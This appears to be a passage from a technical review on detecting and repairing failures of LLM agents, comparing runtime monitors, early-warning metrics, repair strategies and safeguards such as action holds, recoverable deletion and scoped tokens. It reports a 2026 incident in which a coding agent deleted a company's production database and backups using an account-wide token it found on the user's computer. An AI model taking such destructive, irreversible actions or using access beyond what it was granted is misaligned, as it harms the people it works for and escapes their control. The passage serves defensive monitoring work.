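*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compares two monitors for agents, one with memory and one without. Both learn only from healthy runs, and neither calls a language model while the agent works. The accumulating monitor uses a small recurrent network to predict each step from the earlier ones, and adds up the prediction errors with CUSUM. The memoryless monitor measures how far each step is from a typical healthy step.

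Across 1,002 runs with a planted failure, the accumulating monitor detected 645 and the memoryless one 429. The size of the gap depended on how long the run continued after the failure began:

- With at most 3 steps left, the accumulating monitor's detection rate was 0.09 higher.
- With 4 to 8 steps left, it was 0.14 higher.
- With 9 or more steps left, it was 0.40 higher.

The accumulating monitor kept some of its lead in the short group. But on two datasets of short runs, a memoryless monitor was better at ranking failed runs above healthy ones. Dubey counted the steps to the end of the run. If permanent damage comes earlier, the accumulating monitor has even less time to collect evidence.

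Dubey tested the monitors on 771 failed and 1,111 healthy runs from AFTraj-2K, an outside dataset of recorded runs by groups of agents. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the start of the failure, and neither monitor detected any of these. Only 53 failed runs (6.9%) continued for nine steps or more. Of those, the accumulating monitor detected 51% and the memoryless one 17%. With the threshold set for false alarms in 5% of healthy runs, the accumulating monitor detected only 4.8% of all failures.

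The monitor's AUROC on the same data was 0.745. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At a strict threshold, the monitor missed 95% of failures, which a buyer who saw only the AUROC would probably not expect.

A much simpler check was faster. It tests whether a tool's result has a form that the tool can produce, such as a valid weather record from a weather service, and it needs no evidence from later steps. Dubey reports that the check flagged 218 runs, 215 of them within one step of the start of the failure. The 218 runs include agents stuck in loops as well as corrupted tool results. The check flagged only 46% of all corrupted runs.

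The check is very fast but has a c of 0.46 for corrupted results. At a harm rate of 0.1 per step and a delay of one step, its C for those errors would be about 0.42. That is higher than the thorough detector's 0.33, even though the check misses more than half of the errors. It also flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, so its actual false-alarm rate is probably below 0.2% per run. The test design partly explains its speed, because the corrupted result both starts the failure and contains the evidence of it. The check would miss a wrong number in the correct form.

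Dubey also measured a language-model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on some of the runs. The judge recognised all 21 cases where the agent had drifted from its goal but only 18% of the corrupted results. On the same collection of runs, the accumulating monitor detected every corrupted result. These results are good evidence for running different detectors side by side. Requiring the judge to confirm each of the monitor's alarms would reduce false alarms, but it would also discard most of the alarms about corrupted results and add the judge's delay.

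### How early-warning methods measure earliness

Several 2026 methods are designed to predict, while a run is still in progress, that it will fail. Their published results are hard to compare because each uses a different definition of an early warning.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small recurrent network on finished runs to estimate after each step whether the run will end in failure within a chosen number of steps, which it calls the warning horizon. It sets the threshold so that about 10% of successful runs trigger an alarm. *Lead* is the share of the run that remains after the alarm, averaged over all failed runs, with missed failures counting as zero. The table shows the results for two horizons on terminal tasks.

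| Warning horizon | Failed runs flagged | Average lead | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next 3 steps | 96% | 22% of the run | 9.5% |
| Any later point | 88% | 62% of the run | 10.9% |

The monitor with the short horizon flags more failures, but the one with the long horizon warns much earlier. The operator therefore faces the same choice between a thorough and a fast detector, this time when training the monitor. A simpler method also compared, which looks for unusual combinations of actions, flagged every failed run on three of the four benchmarks. Its average lead on those three was only 4% to 8% of the run, or at most three steps in a run of 37.

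Lead has two weaknesses as a substitute for C. First, it is measured to the end of the run, which can come long after the task is lost. The live monitor that Zhao and colleagues tested had a median lead of zero when measured to the point of no return instead. Second, an alarm can come before the agent has made any error. With the longest horizon, Huang and colleagues label every step of a failed run as a warning sign, including the correct steps at the start. Every task in their test also appears in the training data, so the monitor may partly be recognising difficult tasks, which can be useful to an operator but is different from detecting an error.

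Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, explain why early warnings are difficult. Three language models read complete failed runs and conversations from five datasets and rated how relevant each turn was to the failure. Only 5% to 11% of turns got a high rating, and the first came, on average, between 59% and 84% of the way through. A detector that needs such a turn can't give a warning before it appears, however fast it runs. But the models rated the turns with hindsight, and a weaker sign may appear earlier.

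Baidya and colleagues' system has a single setting that operators can adjust for earlier or more accurate alarms without retraining. They plot accuracy against the average time of the alarm and measure the area each method covers. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-only environment, the best frontier model they prompted as a monitor reached a higher maximum accuracy than their system, 0.966 against 0.943. But their system covered a larger area, 0.896 against 0.846, because it could give useful warnings earlier. The average time includes only runs in which an alarm occurred, so a method can appear early because it doesn't flag difficult failures. They therefore also checked how many failures each method flagged at a given time.

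*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition closest to C. For each failed run, a language model marks the first critical error that the agent never corrected. A monitor gets credit only if it stops the run at or after that error and before the run ends. On 1,576 runs by web agents, the best monitors caught about 20% of failures when allowed to stop 5% of successful runs, and about 43% when allowed to stop 20%.

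Those figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Pan and colleagues chose the best threshold for each limit on the same runs they used for scoring. At a risk threshold of 0.5, their monitors stopped 87% to 93% of successful runs when trained with every step of a failed run labelled as failing, but about 28% when trained with only the steps from the critical error onwards labelled that way. A stricter threshold would also have reduced the false stops, so this comparison doesn't show how many more failures the better labels would catch at an equal false-alarm rate.

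| Method | What counts as a catch | Measure of earliness | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Alarm before the last step of a failed run | Share of the run still to come | About 10% of successful runs |
| Baidya and colleagues | Alarm in a run that fails | Share of the run already over | None, but false alarms lower the accuracy |
| Pan and colleagues | Stop between the critical error and the end | Only that it falls in this period | 5% to 20% of successful runs |

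None of these measures shows whether the damage could still be repaired when the alarm was raised. The methods also treat every alarm in a successful run as false, although Zhao and colleagues found that most successful runs contained an error from which the agent recovered. An alarm for such an error is correct, so an operator who calculates C should count it as a catch.

### Scoring detectors at the same false-alarm rate

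Final scores can rank detectors in the wrong order for catching errors early. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared two ways to predict whether a web-research agent would fail: a separate monitor that read the run so far, and the agent's own stated confidence. Halfway through the runs, when there was still time to act, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.680 and the agent's confidence 0.560, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. At the end, the monitor had 0.806 and the agent's confidence 0.933. A buyer who looked only at the final scores would choose the agent's confidence, even though the monitor was better at the halfway point.

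An operator can avoid this by comparing detectors on C at the same false-alarm rate:

1. **Fix the terms.** Decide which loss counts as harm and what share of healthy runs a detector may interrupt. Use runs as long as the intended ones, since false alarms add up with length.
2. **Set each threshold on healthy runs of the same agent.** Reviewers should first remove runs that contain errors. For each remaining run, record the highest risk score the detector gave at any step. With 99 runs and a limit of 10%, the rule that Huang and colleagues use puts the threshold just above the 90th score, counting from the lowest.
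3. **Check the threshold on new healthy runs.** On a customer-service benchmark, the monitors trained by Huang and colleagues flagged 11% to 13% of successful runs instead of the intended 10%. Moving to another agent can be much worse. When Dubey used a monitor on a different model without recalibrating it, it flagged 75% of healthy runs.
4. **Show each detector the same runs with errors, one step at a time.** Record the first flag at or after the start of each error, and the step at which the damage becomes permanent. A flag before the error counts as a false alarm.
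5. **Calculate C for each detector** with the cumulative incidence method, and report errors that it flagged too late as a separate figure.
6. **Compare the result with random alarms.** At a harm rate of 0.1 per step, an alarm that goes off at random on 1% of steps would catch about 9% of errors in time.

Suppose an operator follows these steps with 100 errors from separate tasks and can observe every error until it causes harm. Detector A flags 92 errors before the runs end but only 38 before the harm. Detector B flags 70 before the runs end and 58 before the harm. C is 0.38 for A and 0.58 for B, so B is better, although A has the higher final recall.

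Because both detectors ran on the same errors, the operator can compare them error by error. Both caught the same 30 errors in time, A alone caught another 8, and B alone caught another 28. C is 0.20 higher for B, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.31. Used together, the detectors would catch 66 errors in time, but they might also interrupt more healthy runs than either does alone, so the operator needs to set thresholds for the pair before comparing it with B.

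Harm may come faster or slower in real use than in the test. If detection times don't depend on how quickly harm comes, the operator can keep the recorded flags and recalculate C for harm that comes, say, twice as fast or five times as slowly. If B still does better across the plausible range, the choice is safe. If the ranking reverses within that range, the operator needs a better measurement of the time to harm before choosing.

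## Repairing in time and slowing the damage

An error counts as caught in effective coverage as soon as it is flagged, even though the damage can still become permanent before anyone repairs it. An operator can speed up the repair, but often gains more by slowing the damage.

### Adding repair to the race

The *repair time*, T_r, runs from the flag until the error and its effects are gone. Repair comes in time if T_d + T_r is shorter than T_h. If repairs finish at a constant rate ρ (rho), and the rates of detection and harm are constant too, then

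P(T_d + T_r < T_h) = δ/(δ + μ) × ρ/(ρ + μ)

The first factor is C. The second has the same form because the harm rate is constant. Damage that is still repairable when the error is flagged is no closer to becoming permanent than it was at the start, so repair competes with the same harm rate that detection did.

With δ at 0.5 per step, μ at 0.1 and ρ at 0.2, 83% of errors are detected in time but only 56% are repaired in time. The table shows how much different improvements would help.

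| Change | Detected in time | Repaired in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Detection twice as fast | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Repair twice as fast | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Harm half as fast | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Pause after the flag, which cuts the harm rate to 0.02 during repair | 0.83 | 0.76 |

Repair is the slower stage in this example, so speeding it up helps more than speeding up detection. Even instant detection would raise the chance of repair in time to only 0.67. Halving the harm rate helps as much as doubling the speed of both detection and repair. Pausing the agent helps most in this example, but it works only if the agent's own next actions would cause the damage. A pause can't stop a customer from reading an email that has already been sent, and after a false alarm it delays a run that had no error.

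These figures assume that every repair works. If only 45% do, the chance of a successful repair in time falls from 0.56 to 0.25. If a failed repair leaves the error unchanged, the monitor may flag it again, and repeated attempts would raise the chance to 0.36. This assumes the attempts are independent, which is optimistic if the same agent keeps trying the same wrong fix.

Wang and colleagues use invented rates to illustrate how much recovery can help over a whole run. In their model, each clean step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step with an error present has a 5% chance of making the failure irreversible. If the agent never recovers, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps. With a 25% chance of recovery per step, about 60% do.

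### How repairs fail

Real agents may recover much less often. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the faulty state, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so an agent stuck in a loop soon returned to the loop in a different form.

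The zero is less damning than it looks because the sample leaves out runs that recovered. Also, each record describes the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, so a fault that a response had fully removed would not appear.

The study also suggests that restoring an earlier state is often not enough. Going back to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the error came from the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the error had already contaminated state that several agents shared. A language model made these judgements from the transcripts, and nobody re-ran the agents to test them.

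### Two experiments in which acting helped

Dubey tested repair on runs that had produced a wrong answer. Automated tests recalculated the agent's stated total and checked whether it had made every required tool call. When a test failed, the software rolled the run back to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, then let it continue from there.

A fresh attempt alone recovered 16% of 55 wrong runs. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving any correct values, raised this to 45%. Adding the values did no better, at 36%, although 26 of the 55 messages contained the correct total. The improvement probably came from pointing the agent to the faulty part of its work. Across all 120 runs, the success rate rose from 52% to 73%, and the repairs spoiled no correct answers.

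The rollback happened before the agent delivered its answer, so no harm could occur before the repair. The 45% is therefore an estimate of the chance that a repair works, and it still has to be multiplied by the chance that the repair comes in time. Whether a repair works also depends on the type of error. In a separate test with 25 live runs, a retry fixed four of five cases where the agent had drifted from its goal, but it could not fix a broken tool, which returned the same bad result. The best response to a broken tool was to stop early. Runs caught in a loop ended at step 10 instead of step 30.

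Shen and colleagues tested full restarts, which discard everything, including the agent's plan. Using success rates they had measured at different steps, they found the first step at which starting over, with only the remaining steps available, was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than carrying on. They calculated that restarting there would raise the expected success rate on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57.

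Restarting at the step that a judge model had marked as the first mistake would have lowered the success rate by 0.03 to 0.08. The judges often marked the mistake too late in failed runs. They also marked mistakes in some successful runs, and a restart there throws away a run that was about to succeed. Restarting every run at step 10 would also have thrown away such runs, lowering the success rate by 0.07.

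To check the calculation, they made 240 real restarts from 30 failed runs. The agent succeeded in 39% of them, below the predicted 45% but above the 26% for continuing. The gain from 0.44 to 0.57 is still an upper estimate, because it assumes that the operator never restarts a run that would have succeeded. Finding the right step also takes too many continuations for live work. The weaker agent gained only 0.05, since it had little chance of solving the task from a fresh start.

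### When the repair does new damage

A retry can be harmful if the first attempt worked. An agent that sends a payment and receives no confirmation may send it again. In *UndoBench* (2026), agents completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions but only 39% when the experimenters injected a fault. Simple retries duplicated an outside effect in 53% of trials. Attaching a unique key to each request, so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat, lowered this only to 45%. Wang and colleagues cite another benchmark, LIMBO, in which such keys cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. They also point out that keys derived from the request itself may not match if the agent words its second request differently.

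Undoing a change can erase other people's work in a database, as it did in the file tests described earlier. When Waghmare and Sufi deleted a table that an agent's tool had created, they also destroyed a row that another writer had since added. Later work survived when they restored a record's old value only if nobody had changed the record since.

### Faster detection or slower harm?

When both hazards are constant, C depends only on the ratio of δ to μ, so doubling δ has the same effect as halving μ. With δ at 0.2 and μ at 0.1, C is 0.67, and either change raises it to 0.80. The two changes no longer have the same effect when some errors do permanent damage in the step where they occur. Those errors also limit how high C can go with any detector that acts afterwards. The table adds two measures that work on the action itself. One blocks half of the immediately harmful actions. The other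 holds every action for five steps before it takes effect, while the monitor keeps running.

| Change | C if no harm is immediate | C if a fifth of errors do immediate harm | C if all errors do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Detection twice as fast | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Later harm half as fast | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Check before the action | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Five-step hold | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

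Slowing the harm is better than faster detection only if the operator delays the step that makes the damage permanent. Halving the rate of later harm does not help once an agent has made an irreversible deletion, but holding the deletion before it runs gives the monitor time to catch the error.

Slowing the harm also helps with errors that the monitor never detects. If such an error happens ten steps before the danger ends, the probability of permanent damage is 63% at a harm rate of 0.1 and 39% at 0.05. A faster detector would not change either probability.

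### Five ways to slow or prevent permanent damage

In April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. The deletion led to a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data, apparently in full. The recovery depended on an outside company and could not undo the outage.

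Almost no reviewer could catch an error in nine seconds, so the case is more useful as a guide to what an operator can change before the error happens.

**Checks before irreversible actions** reduce the jump in the harm hazard when such an action is taken, but don't change the hazard between these actions. Their main drawback is that they interrupt the work. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs that contained no attack and found that their approval rule would have interrupted them 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without a request. Asking only about the most severe actions would have cut the requests to 1,087. But in 29 runs with a successful attack, this narrower rule would have stopped the harmful action in only 9, while the full rule would have stopped it in all 29. These were planted attacks, so the rates for an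 agent's own errors may differ. A person who has to approve something in most runs may also stop reading the requests carefully.

**Delayed commitment** keeps the harm hazard near zero until the operator releases the action. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that makes reversible changes in a separate copy of the agent's working state and holds outgoing actions in an outbox. It checks the whole sequence before releasing anything, which can reveal a violation spread over several steps that look harmless. The delay can stall the agent, because if it needs a reply to an email, it cannot continue until the email has been sent. Holding an action also helps little if evidence of the error appears only after release, for example in a customer's complaint.

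**Recoverable deletion** gives people a fixed period in which to restore deleted data. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted data for 48 hours, but the API that the agent used deleted it at once. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company has since applied the 48-hour period to both. If people notice a missing database after 12 hours on average, at a constant rate, they will notice 98% of deletions within that period. If they take two months on average, as they might for an old archive, they will notice about 3%. The operator pays for the extra storage and must keep data that a customer may have wanted gone.

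Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists deletion among the irreversible actions for which operators most need real-time detection. The Railway case suggests making deletion recoverable first where possible, because a fairly slow detector is then good enough. Until that is done, even a very fast detector is too late unless it can block the command.

**Backups** protect against errors that damage data without deleting it. With backups, the harm hazard jumps when the last clean one expires, so the operator has to keep them for longer than detection and repair take. The average detection time is a poor guide to how long that is. If errors are detected at a constant rate and detection takes 10 days on average, keeping backups for 10 days covers only 63% of errors. Covering 95% takes 30 days and covering 99% takes 46, plus the time needed for the repair.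 Backups take up storage, and restoring one loses any good work done since it was made, unless somebody can merge that work back in.

The agent must also be unable to delete the backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane, the founder of PocketOS, complained that the backups were on the same volume as the live data and that one command could remove both. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also had copies at another site, and that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too.

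**Limits on scope** reduce both the share of errors that can do serious harm and the size of the loss when one does. The agent in the PocketOS case found an access token on the user's computer that covered the whole account, although Railway offered tokens for a single project. A narrower token could have confined the mistake to a test environment. A cap on how many records an agent may change per hour instead slows damage that grows with time. Both make the agent less useful, because it will sometimes have to wait for a person to grant the access it needs.

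### Choosing what to change first

The right first change depends on when the harm becomes permanent, which the operator can measure from logs and test runs.

1. Sort the errors by the loss they can cause, and measure how long detection, repair and harm take in each group.
2. Find the shape of the harm in the table below to choose a first change for each group.
3. Estimate how much loss each change would prevent, and start with the one that prevents the most for its cost.
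4. Measure again afterwards, because the change may have altered the shape of the harm.

| Measured shape of harm | First thing to change |
|---|---|
| Immediate for many errors | Remove the permission, or make the action recoverable; if neither is possible, hold it or check it first |
| Fixed deadline | Move the deadline past nearly all detection and repair times |
| Mostly in the first few steps | Hold the action for those steps |
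| Roughly constant | Speed up the slower of detection and repair, or pause the agent during repair |
| Rising after a quiet period | Schedule the check early enough to leave time for repair |
| Growing with every step | Limit how much the agent can change per hour |

In an invented example, an agent maintains a company's customer database. The operator examines 100 errors and finds three groups:

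- **Ten wrong deletions.** Each is permanent at once and costs $50,000.
- **Sixty wrong values in live records.** Detection takes 2 hours on average, repair 5 hours and permanent harm 10 hours, all at constant rates. Each costs $500 if the repair comes too late.
- **Thirty silent corruptions of older records.** Detection takes 5 days on average, at a constant rate, and restoring the data takes a day. The company keeps backups for 7 days, so a flag has to come within 6. Each costs $10,000 if it comes later.

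The next table assumes that every repair works and that undoing a deletion takes only minutes. It also assumes that people notice deletions after 12 hours on average, again at a constant rate.

| Group | Repaired in time now | First change | Repaired in time afterwards | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong deletions | 0% | Keep deleted data for 48 hours | 98% | About $490,000 |
| Wrong values | 56% | Repair twice as fast | 67% | About $3,300 |
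| Silent corruptions | 70% | Keep backups for 30 days | 99.7% | About $89,000 |

The operator should deal with deletions first, even though they are the rarest errors. If the agent never needs to delete anything, removing its permission to do so is cheaper than making deletion recoverable and prevents the whole $500,000 loss. Otherwise, the operator should make deletion recoverable and make sure the agent's token can't empty the store of deleted data or shorten the 48-hour recovery period. A faster monitor that acts only after the delete command would prevent none of this loss.

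The next change is to keep backups for longer. With both changes in place, the expected loss falls from about $604,000 to $23,000 per 100 errors, and more than half of the remaining loss comes from wrong values. At that point, faster repair of live records becomes worth paying for. Doubling the speed of repair would save about $3,300 per 100 errors, compared with $1,500 for doubling the speed of detection.
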